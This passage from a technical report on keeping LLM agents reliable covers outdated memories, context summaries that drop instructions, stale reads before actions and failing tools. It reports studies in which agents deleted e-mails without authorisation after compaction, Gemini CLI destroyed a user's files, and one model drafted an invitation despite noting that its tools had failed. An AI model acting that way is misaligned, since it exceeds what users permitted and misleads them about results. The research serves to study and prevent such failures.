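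GLOVE stores experience as triples (s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a the action and s′ the outcome. Suppose the agent has learned that clicking "Change flight" on the booking page opens a calendar. After each action, GLOVE does the following:

1. It looks up all stored records with the same action in a matching situation. If there are none, the agent is exploring something new and there is nothing to check.
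2. It calculates how often the latest outcome appears in those records. If the share is below a set threshold, the outcome counts as a surprise.
3. It counts consecutive surprises for that action in that situation. An ordinary outcome resets the count to zero.
4. When the count reaches a limit, it repeats the action α times in the same situation and notes each outcome.
5. It deletes the old matching records and stores the new outcomes in their place.

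If "Change flight" now opens a travel insurance offer, that counts as a surprise because the outcome has never appeared before. The limit on consecutive surprises guards against replacing a good record after a single bad page load.

How many repetitions are enough depends on how predictable the environment is. Suppose an action has K possible outcomes and nothing changes during the test. Measure the error of the estimated probabilities by adding up the differences between estimated and true values over all outcomes. The chance that this error exceeds ε after α repetitions is at most 2^K · e^(−αε²/2). Setting that expression equal to δ, the risk one is willing to accept, and solving for α gives

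α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

For an action that either works or fails, K is 2. If the error must be at most 0.2 with 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Then K ln 2 is 1.386 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996. Twice their sum is 8.764, and dividing by 0.04 gives 219.1, so 220 repetitions are enough. The error is summed over both outcomes, so 0.2 means each estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the truth. The formula gives more repetitions than necessary, since a calculation specific to two outcomes gives 185. Halving the permitted error would make either number about four times as large.

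If the action always has the same outcome, one repetition is enough. The method is practical because most buttons and data formats behave this way, at least between redesigns. Few companies would call an airline's service 220 times to learn how often it fails. Yin and Du recommend starting with a few repetitions and adding more only if the results remain inconsistent. A fare doesn't need this testing, because the harness can read it again just before paying.

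### How well the tests worked

Yin and Du let agents build up memories in one environment, then changed it twice. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, clicking "Buy Now" led to an advertisement page where only one button completed the purchase, and each change switched which button that was. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, and the changes moved the holes. The table gives the percentage of successful rounds with GPT-4o before the changes, after the first and after the second.

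| Memory | WebShop | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 0 |
| Plain retrieval of past experience | 85, 0, 0 | 85, 0, 0 |
| Plain retrieval with GLOVE | 85, 85, 95 | 80, 75, 80 |
| MemoryBank, which gives older records less weight | 85, 20, 20 | 80, 0, 45 |
| MemoryBank with GLOVE | 100, 90, 85 | 80, 70, 65 |

After the changes, an agent with plain retrieval did no better than one with no memory. Showing the agent more of its past didn't help either. In another WebShop test, an agent that saw a complete successful run from the original shop at every step succeeded 95% of the time before the changes and 0% after both of them.

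Each figure in the table comes from only 20 rounds. A result of 15 successes out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%, so small differences could be due to chance. The falls to zero and the recoveries are far too large for that. Yin and Du also repeated one FrozenLake comparison ten times with Qwen3-30B. After the second change, plain retrieval succeeded in 0% of rounds and GLOVE in 75%.

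The age of the models is a bigger concern. Besides GPT-4o, Yin and Du used Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several Llama and Qwen models, and a current model might detect without help that a page no longer matches its memory. Their results show signs of this. Several of the stronger models handled the first FrozenLake change unaided, and GLOVE lowered Grok-3's success rate from 95% to 70% with one type of memory.

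The tests add few steps until the environment changes. In WebShop, an agent with MemoryBank took 116 steps over the 20 rounds before the changes, and 118 with GLOVE. After the first change, the totals were 128 without GLOVE and 254 with it, and after the second they were 136 and 419.

The amount of checking also depends on which situations count as the same. When GLOVE ignored product details such as colour and size, it treated different pages as the same and kept finding false contradictions. It then used about 39 steps per round on checks, compared with 1.5 when it took some of those details into account, and the agent earned less reward.

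### Why keeping the newest record fails

Overwriting each record with the latest outcome is simpler than testing it, but can leave an agent with an outdated record that it never corrects. Yin and Du tried this in FrozenLake with Qwen3-30B. After the first change, the agent learned that moving down from a certain square led into a hole, and it succeeded in 16 of 20 rounds. The second change made that move safe, but the agent failed all 20 rounds. It did not move down once in 381 actions because its newest record still listed the move as unsafe, so it never saw the outcome that would have corrected the record.

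Stored memory can also become outdated when ordinary business tools change. If a partner's booking service rejects a flight change in March, the agent may record that the service doesn't work and use another one from then on. The partner fixes the fault in April, but the record stays the same. The agent can't tell from the record's age that it is outdated, because it is still the newest record about that service.

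Clearing the memory at regular intervals gets the agent to try such actions again, but it deletes good records along with bad ones. When its memory was cleared every 30 steps, the agent succeeded in 5 of 20 rounds after the first change and 7 of 20 after the second, compared with 16 and 15 with GLOVE. When every method had 310 steps, including those GLOVE used for its tests, GLOVE completed 31 rounds and the best alternative completed 18.

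Yin and Du credit GLOVE with the ability to test suspect records even when the agent avoids the action involved. However, their printed algorithm starts a check only from an action the agent has just taken, and they do not explain how a record about an avoided action comes under suspicion. A developer who wants such records tested should probably schedule the checks, for example by having the harness send the partner's service a harmless query once a week.

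### When the agent cannot safely repeat an action

An agent must not repeat some actions, such as charging a customer's card, just to check whether its memory is right. For these actions, GLOVE has a slower variant that stops retrieving the contradicted record, adds the action to a list of open questions, and waits for evidence from later tasks, harmless checks or user feedback. Once it has enough evidence, it replaces the old records as before.

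In a FrozenLake comparison, this variant recovered from two changes by rounds 32 and 54, while the version that repeats actions recovered by rounds 26 and 45. The gap could be much wider for an action the agent rarely takes. Until the evidence arrives, the agent has no usable record for that action, so if the action is a payment, it is better left to a person or to a route known to work.

Neither variant can detect a change that has no visible effect. In one WebShop test, the pages stayed the same but the product that counted as a "warm color" changed from yellow to red, and this showed only in the score. GLOVE raised the score of plain retrieval from 75 to 93.8 points in that test. An agent that books travel gets no score after each booking, so if customers don't complain, it may never learn that they now mean something different by "a morning flight".

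### Instructions that vanish from summaries

When a long run produces more text than fits in the context, most harnesses compact it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how the harness sends the whole history to the model with a request for a summary, which then replaces the history. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Google's Gemini CLI do this, and Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

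An agent can recover some of what the summary leaves out, such as code it has written, by opening the files again. But if the user wrote "don't touch the payment module" in the chat and the summary omits it, the agent has nowhere to look it up.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how often summaries omit instructions, using tasks in which agents rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agents had three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries omitted instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

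Task scores barely reflected the loss, as with the missing restrictions in AM-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted the context early and often or late and rarely.

Salle and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to count the missing rules, and the counts come from only two programs. They also triggered compaction much earlier than harnesses normally do, to observe many summaries per run. The finding that rules are steadily lost from one summary to the next is more trustworthy than the exact shares.

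In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would still follow an instruction after its context was summarised. Prompted by a reported case of e-mail deletion, they asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted no e-mails before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

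The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions followed in 2 of those 25 (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) in which the instruction was lost. When the experimenters restated the instruction right after the summary, deletions still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions. *Governance Decay* (2026) separates two causes of such failures. A summary can drop an instruction, or the model can attend to it less and less while it remains in a long context. Restoring the text fixes only the first problem.

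In a larger test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long chats, tool-use sessions and research runs. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them, far less than the two-thirds of rules that survived the first summary in the programming tasks. This is probably because they mostly used smaller open models to write the summaries, and because many of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together, where one instruction near the start is easy to overlook. No summarising method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 instructions that occurred naturally in real coding tasks.

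Summaries of the tool-use sessions kept up to about 90% of the instructions when the histories were 10,000 tokens long, and a smaller share as the histories grew. A harness that compacts earlier may therefore lose fewer instructions each time, but it compacts more often.

### Storing instructions outside the summary

Asking the summariser to preserve instructions helps, but fewer than 40% still survived in the long chats. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had more success with a separate extractor that collects the user's standing instructions in their own list, which the harness attaches to every summary. This kept more than 90% of the instructions in all three settings, and models complied with them 93% to 96% of the time in a multiple-choice test. *Governance Decay* proposes a similar fix called "constraint pinning".

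The task contract is already safe from summaries, because the harness keeps it outside the context. Instructions that arrive during the run are easier to lose. If the customer writes at 12:02 that she doesn't want a flight before 9 a.m., the harness has to add this to the stored conditions, or the next summary may omit it.

A protected instruction can also become outdated. At 12:05 the customer withdraws her approval, and a list that still contains "approved up to 100 euros" would restore a permission she no longer gives. Like other memories, entries on the list therefore need a source, a date and a status that new evidence can change. If a prohibition must hold without exception, such as no deletions before approval, the harness should block the tool call. A reminder in the context is too weak, as the 13 sessions with deletions show.

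### Choosing a method

These methods address different problems, so a company may need several. The travel agent could use CUPMEM's verdicts for customer preferences, occasional harmless tests of what it has learned about booking sites, and a protected list for the customer's instructions.

| Method | Main costs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Judge old entries when new evidence arrives (CUPMEM) | Extra model calls after each session, and a set of fields designed in advance | Facts about people, who often reveal changes indirectly |
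| Validity dates | Little storage, but something must still decide when an entry ends | Facts with known start and end dates, such as a passport or a discount |
| Patch history (EvoMem) | A growing log and more text in the context, for modest average gains | Rules with several versions in use, and preferences that may return |
| Repeat an action after surprises (GLOVE) | Two to three times as many steps after a change in WebShop, and few extra steps otherwise | Harmless, repeatable actions with predictable outcomes |
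| Set a contradicted record aside and wait for evidence (GLOVE's slower variant) | Slower recovery, with no usable record in the meantime | Payments, bookings and messages |
| Clear memory at regular intervals | Loss of good records along with bad ones | Knowledge that the agent can quickly and cheaply relearn |
| Keep instructions in a separate list | An extraction step, a little space in every context, and upkeep when instructions change | Long runs in which the user sets limits or must give approval |

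## Acting when the situation may have changed since the agent last looked

An agent with a correct memory and a clear contract can still act on old information, because it spends a long time deciding what to do between reading a state and acting on it (the check-to-use gap). An ordinary booking program can read a price and send a payment within milliseconds, but an agent's language model may write hundreds of words of reasoning before it requests the payment, and the price can change in the meantime.

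*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes home page. Shortly after the page appears in its normal layout, an advertisement loads and covers part of it. A person would notice the advertisement and avoid it, but an agent that chose where to click from the first view clicks on the advertisement instead.

### How long the gap lasts

A browser agent typically takes 5 to 15 seconds for each round of reasoning, according to Jiang and colleagues. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured a shorter gap with the older model GPT-4o, averaging 1.7 seconds between two dependent tool calls. The gap is far longer when the agent waits for a person, as when the customer took two hours to approve her flight change.

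Lilienthal and Hong also counted how many everyday tasks contain such a gap. Their test collection, TOCTOU-Bench (short for "time of check to time of use"), has 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, each with at least two tool calls. They counted a gap whenever one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed, and found one in 56 of the 66 tasks. A change could cause trouble in those tasks, but how often it does depends on how quickly the facts change.

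Suppose that during a sale the fare changes every 10 minutes on average, and the agent pays 30 seconds after reading it. In the formula 1 − e^(−rt), rt is 30/600, or 0.05, so the chance of acting on an old fare is about 5%. Over 20 such actions, the gaps add up to 10 minutes, so rt is 1 and the chance of acting on at least one old fare is about 63%.

| Gap before each action | Chance of an old fare in one action | Chance of at least one in 20 actions |
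|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.9% | 63% |
| 10 seconds | 1.7% | 28% |
| Half a second | 0.08% | 1.7% |

Rereading the fare half a second before each payment therefore removes most of the risk, but only if the harness compares the new fare with the limit in ordinary code. If the harness passes it to the model instead, the model takes another 30 seconds and the gap is as long as before.

The harness should also decide when to reread. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with tool calls and found that they often failed to account for the time that had passed between messages. As a result, they sometimes relied too much on earlier tool results and sometimes too little.

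### Checking a web page just before clicking

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine web pages of their own and five real websites. On their own pages, they timed a change to occur while the agent was planning. In some cases the layout moved, as when a subscription box appeared where a link had been. In others a value changed, as when the price of a ticket rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had been told to buy it for at most $600. In the rest, something expired, such as a one-time login code.

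Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases, and the other three failed in nine. Most of the seven click on a screen position. The other three select a button by its identity in the page's code, so a shifted layout didn't mislead them, but a changed price or an expired code did. The test pages were built to change on schedule, so these results show how agents respond to a change but give little evidence of how often such changes occur on ordinary websites.

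The remedy in the study works in three steps:

1. When the agent reads the page, the harness switches on two monitors that browsers already provide. One records changes to the page's content, and the other records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. The monitors keep recording while the model plans.
3. Just before the click, the harness looks at the record. If it is empty, the harness carries out the click. Otherwise it cancels the click and alerts the user.

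Jiang and colleagues added this remedy to one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. They counted a case as a failure if even one run went wrong. All 14 cases failed without the remedy, even when the agent's instructions warned about page changes, and none failed with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click.

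Zero failures here means the agent never took the wrong action, not that it always finished the task. An agent is right to stop when a price is above the limit, but one that stops because its login code has expired still can't log in.

The check can also cause unnecessary pauses, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, because many pages constantly refresh their advertisements or other small elements. A company could reduce these pauses by monitoring only what the action depends on, such as the fare and the payment button. The monitors also cover only the page in the browser. If the airline raises the fare on its server and the page still displays the old one, the monitors record no change.

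Closing the remaining 0.13-second gap would require browser support. Jiang and colleagues propose a command that clicks only if a stated condition still holds, but browsers don't currently offer one.

### Letting the service check the condition

Many databases and online services already offer a similar feature called a conditional write. Suppose the booking service returns the customer's booking with version number 17 and raises the number whenever the booking changes. The harness stores the number and later sends the request "change this booking if its version is still 17". The service compares the numbers and makes the change in one indivisible step, so the booking can't change in between. If the booking is now at version 18, the service rejects the request, and the agent has to read the booking again.

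HTTP, the web's standard protocol, has a header called If-Match that can make a write succeed only if the data hasn't changed since it was read. Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, uses a field called resourceVersion for this, and Amazon's database DynamoDB accepts conditions with a write.

A changed version number doesn't necessarily make the action wrong. The airline may have updated a meal option on the booking, which doesn't affect the new date. The agent can instead ask the service to check the facts that matter, for example "change this booking if the price is at most 100 euros and nobody has changed it already".

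Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these approaches on a real database with 16 operations, such as deleting a file or restarting a job. They made a change after the agent last looked but before it wrote. Some changes made the planned operation unsafe, and others were harmless.

| The write goes through only if | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Trials completed safely |
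|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | 0 | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version number is the same | 0 | 80% | 38.1% |
| The stated condition still holds | 0 | 0% | 74.4% |

They also tested the method most developers would try first, which is to reread the record and then write without any condition. It produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing with no check. Harmful changes made up five of the eleven scripted situations, also 45.5%, so evidently all of them got through. This is the worst case, because the experimenters always placed the change between the second reading and the write. In ordinary use, few changes would fall in such a short interval, so rereading makes an error unlikely. A conditional write rules out errors for the facts it covers.

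The stated condition has to include everything that matters. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and the check missed all five. If the agent's condition covers only the price, the service will accept a change to a flight that now has an overnight stop. A version number can catch changes nobody thought of, if they affect the same record. It may be the better choice for rare, serious actions, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm.

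The harness, not the model, should store the version number. When models had to copy it into their requests, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. One model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had read in 43.7% of its requests. If that number matched the record's new version, the database accepted a write it should have refused. With the number stored in the harness, there were no unsafe writes. The main test used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models may copy the number more accurately, but storing it in the harness adds very little overhead.

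Conditional writes don't work on a website that offers neither version numbers nor conditions. They can also check only the data the service has access to. The airline can check its own fare and booking record, but the customer's approval is in the travel company's system, and her card balance is at the bank.

### Locking and reserving

A lock prevents everyone else from changing something until the agent has finished. With a reservation, the service promises to hold a price or a seat for a limited time. If the airline had held the 80-euro fare until the evening, the customer could have taken two hours to reply without risking a higher price. Rereading the fare only lets the agent detect an increase, not prevent one.

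Locks work poorly for agents because agents are slow. A database usually holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent that reads a file and then reasons about it may hold one for minutes. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured the effect on ten tasks in which several agents worked on the same data or servers at once. With locks, the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have by taking turns. Each run averaged 0.81 deadlocks, in which agents wait for each other's locks and none can continue.

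The usual alternative is to let all agents work without locks, check for conflicts at the end, and redo the work of any agent whose information has changed. This ran at 0.93 times the speed of taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, because each conflict meant discarding minutes of reasoning. Agents with no coordination were fast but passed only 13% of the trials.

*CoAgent* also describes a case in which rereading would not have prevented the error. Agent A listed the services running a faulty program version on a cluster of servers. Before A repaired them, agent B copied one, as its task required. A then repaired only the services on its list, so the copy remained faulty, yet both agents reported success. If B had reread the service just before copying it, it would have found nothing new, because the service was still faulty.

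Lyu and colleagues' own system notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read. The agent judges whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on it. On the ten tasks, this was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens, with correctness within 5% of that of taking turns. The main weakness is that the agent can misjudge whether a notification is relevant, which happened in 5% of trials with an inexpensive model. The method also requires all the agents to work through the same software, so an agent booking a flight would not be notified when a stranger buys the last cheap seat on the airline's website.

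*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends taking the lock before the agent reads anything if wasting a model call would be worse than missing a chance to collaborate. But in its test with an editor and a reviewer, locking discarded the reviewer's change in every session, as did checking at the end.

### Combining the check and the action in one tool

Developers can also combine the check and the action in one tool, so that the model doesn't have to run between them. For example, a single tool can read the fare, compare it with the limit and pay if the fare is low enough. When Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of tools this way in their simulated workplace chat, the average gap between check and action fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

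Finding the pairs to combine is difficult. Lilienthal and Hong asked GPT-4o to identify them from the tools' descriptions. The resulting detector caught 25% of the risky sequences in the reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Rewriting the user's request to encourage safer plans only reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53.

With all three measures together, the share of runs containing a gap reportedly fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 risky plans out of 66. The figures would fit if the detector counted the gaps, since 14% of 55 and 12% of 66 are both about 8. The reduction in the gap's length is more dependable than the drop in the share of runs. To choose the pairs, a developer is better off using the list of facts from the task contract, which already shows what each action depends on.

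Often the service decides which of these methods a company can use.

| Method | What it needs from the service | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reread just before acting | A fast way to read the current state | The state changes in the last fraction of a second, or the service displays an old value |
| Write only if the version is unchanged | A version number, and a write request that accepts it | Websites without version numbers, and records that change constantly for harmless reasons |
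| Write only if a condition holds | A write request that accepts conditions, such as a maximum price | Conditions nobody listed, and facts held in other systems |
| Lock | Permission to block other users | Slow agents, deadlocks, and public services that don't grant locks |
| Reserve | A hold on the price or seat with a known end | The hold ends before the agent acts, or the service charges for it |
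| Combine check and action in one tool | Ordinary read and write requests | A short gap remains, and the tool can only stop if something unforeseen happens |

If the airline has only a website, the travel company can still write a combined tool that rereads the total on the payment page and clicks to pay only if the total is at most 100 euros. The tool should also check the company's own record of the customer's approval, which may have expired or been withdrawn since noon.

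### How often to reconsider the plan

Getting the current fare doesn't fix a plan based on the old one, so the agent sometimes has to rethink the whole plan. Doing so after every step would take a lot of time, but an agent that never does so may finish a plan that no longer makes sense.

Researchers studied this trade-off long before language models. *Introducing the Tileworld* argues that an agent is unlikely to decide rationally if it ignores how long its reasoning takes and what changes in the meantime. The paper describes a simulated robot in a changing, unpredictable world, and experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world.

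Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) compares two types of agent in a simplified Tileworld. A bold agent completes its current plan before considering another, while a cautious one reconsiders before every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because reconsidering was rarely useful, and cautious agents did better when it changed quickly. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011), which summarises these findings, reports somewhat similar results from its own tests, in which the more cautious agents did better in a highly dynamic simulation.

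A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose reconsidering takes c seconds, the agent does it every T seconds, and changes make the plan obsolete r times per second on average. The agent then spends about c/T of its time reconsidering. Each change wastes the work done until the next reconsideration, which is T/2 seconds on average, so wasted work takes up about rT/2 of its time. The sum of the two is smallest when

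T = √(2c/r)

If reconsidering takes 15 seconds and a change spoils the plan every 10 minutes on average, T is √(2 × 15 × 600), or about 134 seconds. If a change spoils the plan only every 10 hours, T is about 17 minutes. The calculation assumes that work on an obsolete plan is wasted but harmless, so it doesn't apply to payments, each of which needs its own check. It also assumes that reconsidering is quick compared with the time between changes. If reconsidering takes as long as the time between changes, the new plan is often out of date by the time it is ready.

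*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in three games: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. Each game advanced whenever the model had generated a set number of tokens, even if it had not yet chosen an action. *Gaia2* also keeps its clock running while the model works, but in these games a delay of one step could be fatal.

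A planning agent, which reasoned at length, scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had plenty of time and 0.05 when it had little. In one game, the snake moved while the agent was thinking, so the agent followed an outdated plan and hit a wall. A reactive agent, which had to answer within each step, coped with time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones.

Wen and colleagues then ran a planner and a reactive model in parallel and let the reactive model read the planner's unfinished reasoning. This pair scored 0.58 under the highest time pressure and 0.50 on the hard games. It also came first in all three games when the experimenters measured real time instead of tokens, though its lead in the snake game was small (0.45 against 0.37). The main tests used only DeepSeek models. The method needs access to the planner's reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did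 not provide at the time.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to handle both demands. A model trained in games that waited for its moves lost at least 97% of its reward when the games ran fast. On one road-crossing task at the highest speed, it failed every round because a car hit it before it finished reasoning.

Two changes to training helped most at moderate speed in the snake game. Training in games that didn't wait for the model raised the score from 0.16 to 0.56. Adding each new view of the game to the model's context while it was reasoning then raised the score to 0.94. At the highest speed, adding these views raised the score only from 0.55 to 0.60, probably because the model had so little time to use them. Starting with slow games and gradually speeding them up then raised it to 0.85.

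These results come from one small model in two simple games, and flight bookings change far more slowly than traffic in a game. A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way, but its harness can stop the model mid-reasoning and restart it with new information. Each restart loses some work, so the harness should do this only when something on the run's list of facts has changed. For example, it should interrupt the model when the customer writes at 12:05 that she wants to keep her old flight, but not when a new meal option appears.

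## Handling tools that fail, change or report success wrongly

Rereading a fare just before paying helps only if the tool that reads it works. The tool's reply is usually the agent's only evidence of what the tool did, and that reply can be missing, wrong or in a format the agent can no longer parse.

### Four cases in the log

Suppose the agent tells the airline's service to move the customer's booking from 13 to 14 May. The log might contain any of these:

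| What happened | Log entry | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returned an error | `change_booking: error, network problem` | The service may have refused the request, or carried it out before the connection failed. |
| The tool returned nothing | `change_booking: no reply after 60 seconds` | The change may or may not have happened. |
| The tool reported success, but nothing changed | `change_booking: ok`, then `get_booking: 13 May` | The change failed. Without the second entry, this log would look like that of a successful run. |
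| The tool changed after the agent learned to use it | `get_fare: price 80` at 10:00, then `get_fare: base_price 65, taxes 15` at noon | The call worked, but anything that still looks for "price" will misread the reply. |

An agent can easily mistake a tool's silence for failure. In *Windows terminal commands hang on "Running..."*, a user of Google's coding environment Antigravity reports that the terminal changed folder as instructed, but the tool stayed on "Running…" until it timed out. An agent that assumed the command had failed would repeat it. Repeating a folder change is harmless, but repeating a payment could charge the customer twice unless the request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise the repeat.

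### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, reportedly destroyed a user's files because it had a false belief about what a tool had done. The user was Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware, who published an account titled *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* and a summary on Slashdot give this sequence:

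1. Gupta asked the agent to move all the files from his coding experiments into a new folder.
2. The agent ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, but no folder appeared.
3. The agent continued as if the folder existed and ran a series of move commands.
4. Each move overwrote the file before it, until only the last file remained.
5. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the moves. It searched, found nothing and admitted that the files were gone.

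A press report in the AI Incident Database explains the fourth step, citing Gupta's analysis. The Windows move command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist. It therefore gave the first file the name meant for the folder, then gave each later file the same name, overwriting the one before.

It is unclear why the agent believed that the folder existed. Gemini's closing message suggested that `mkdir` "likely failed silently", but this was a guess made afterwards. The incident record describes a failed command that the agent misinterpreted, so the agent may have misread an error message.

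Either way, listing the folders after step 2 would have revealed the problem. A move tool that does not overwrite files would also have limited the damage, because it would have stopped at the second file, leaving the first renamed but intact. According to the closing message, security limits kept the agent from searching outside the project folder. If the new folder was supposed to be there, the agent may not have been able to check it. An agent should therefore be able to read every location it can write to.

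### Giving up too early and checking too little

Gemini CLI missed a failure and carried on. Agents also give up after failures they do notice. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in a test with 315 simulated tools for tasks such as messaging, shopping, flights and share trading. More than 150 of the tools depend on each other. For example, before sending a message, an agent may have to look up the recipient's identifier, unblock the contact and request extra access rights.

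Each of the 47 tasks starts from a number called a seed, which sets the initial data and determines which calls fail. Changing the seed varies these conditions, and any run's starting conditions can be reproduced by reusing its seed. When the agent finishes, a program compares the final state with the correct one. The run succeeds only if the agent made every required change and no others.

| | Tasks solved | Required changes made | Working tool calls per task |
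|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 97.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 85.8% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7% | 81.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 75.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 2.6 |

With only 47 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points for a model scoring near 50%, so the order of the middle three models is uncertain. The newest models tested are from late 2025, and current ones may do better. Li and colleagues don't report how often tools failed, so it's unclear from the scores how much of the difficulty came from failures.

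GPT-5.1 made few calls because it gave up early. In one task it had to like a friend's latest post, and the tool returned the message "It appears there's a network issue, please try again." GPT-5.1 told the user that it couldn't complete the action, and didn't try again. In the reference solution, the agent calls another tool that speeds up the network, then repeats the request. GPT-5.1 did report the failure correctly and changed nothing by mistake, which is better than falsely claiming success.

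Gemini 3 Flash recovered easily from a more specific error. When it tried to sell some shares, the tool returned an error saying that the trading password had to be entered first. The model requested the password and repeated the order. The same thing happened with the next two orders, but before the fourth, it requested the password without getting the error first. These are single runs of different models, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that an error message should name the missing step.

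The same run ended with a mistake that produced no error message. Gemini 3 Flash had to book a flight for the user, Bobby Shaw, but booked the seat for Carl Lee, the only passenger on file. The reference solution also shows an unpaid booking for Lee left over from earlier. The agent never checked the list of pending bookings before it called a tool that pays for all of them, and the tool correctly reported success. Li and colleagues call the habit behind such mistakes "clean-slate" bias, the assumption that nothing is left over from before.

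An empty result can also mislead. Searches for "seedless grapes" and for "grapes" both returned "ok" and an empty list, although one shop sold "thompson seedless grape". Gemini 3 Flash browsed the fruit shops and found it, but a less persistent agent could have told the user that no grapes were for sale.

Descriptions of all the tools take up about 30,000 tokens, so a company may want to show the agent only those that look relevant. When Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash only the 60 tools closest in meaning to the request, its success rate fell from 55% to 28%. The rate was 37% when the agent could search for tools as it worked. A request to like a post gives no hint that the agent may need a tool for speeding up the network, so tools needed for recovery should probably always be available.

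### When a different tool starts working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested whether agents switch tools when the one they rely on stops working without warning. In the main experiment, agents handled a series of meeting requests using three groups of five tools. All 15 tools looked up free times and had the same inputs and output format. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure with no explanation.

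Group A worked for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then copied each session into three branches. B kept working in one, A worked again in another, and C worked for the first time in the third. Each model did this 16 times. The table shows the percentage of the first 25 requests in each branch that the agents completed.

| Model | B continues to work | A works again | C works for the first time |
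|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose group A at the start and never switched. When two of group A's tools failed, it wrote "All failed" in its reasoning, but it took a meeting time from a time-zone tool's reply and drafted the invitation anyway. It did the same for all 25 requests after group C began to work.

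GPT-5.5 did better largely by calling several groups. After the change to C, it used all three groups in 51% of requests. This is a reasonable precaution for looking up times, though it requires extra calls. With tools that make bookings or payments, calling several groups could buy duplicate tickets if more than one group works.

Ye also measured how closely each agent kept to the working group. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of its calls that went to the working group after each change point, the score is their product:

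Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes scores 0.25, even if it completes every request. A low score can therefore result from wasted calls or failed tasks.

Instructing the models to reuse whichever tool last succeeded, and to switch groups after a failure, raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. It barely helped MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32). Replacing the bare failure with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable, without naming an alternative, made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, though Ye tried this in only five runs with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek. Still, a company that needs its agent to stop using a broken tool is safer blocking the tool in the harness. Ye mentions external control as an option for the weaker models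 but didn't test it.

The wording of tool descriptions matters too. In a cloud storage version with five groups, GPT-5.5 called all five per request when Ye presented them as parts of one service, but an average of 1.15 when Ye presented them as rival providers of the same thing. Descriptions should therefore state which tools are interchangeable. This doesn't ensure that the agent picks a working one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also narrowed its choice, but to a group that wasn't working.

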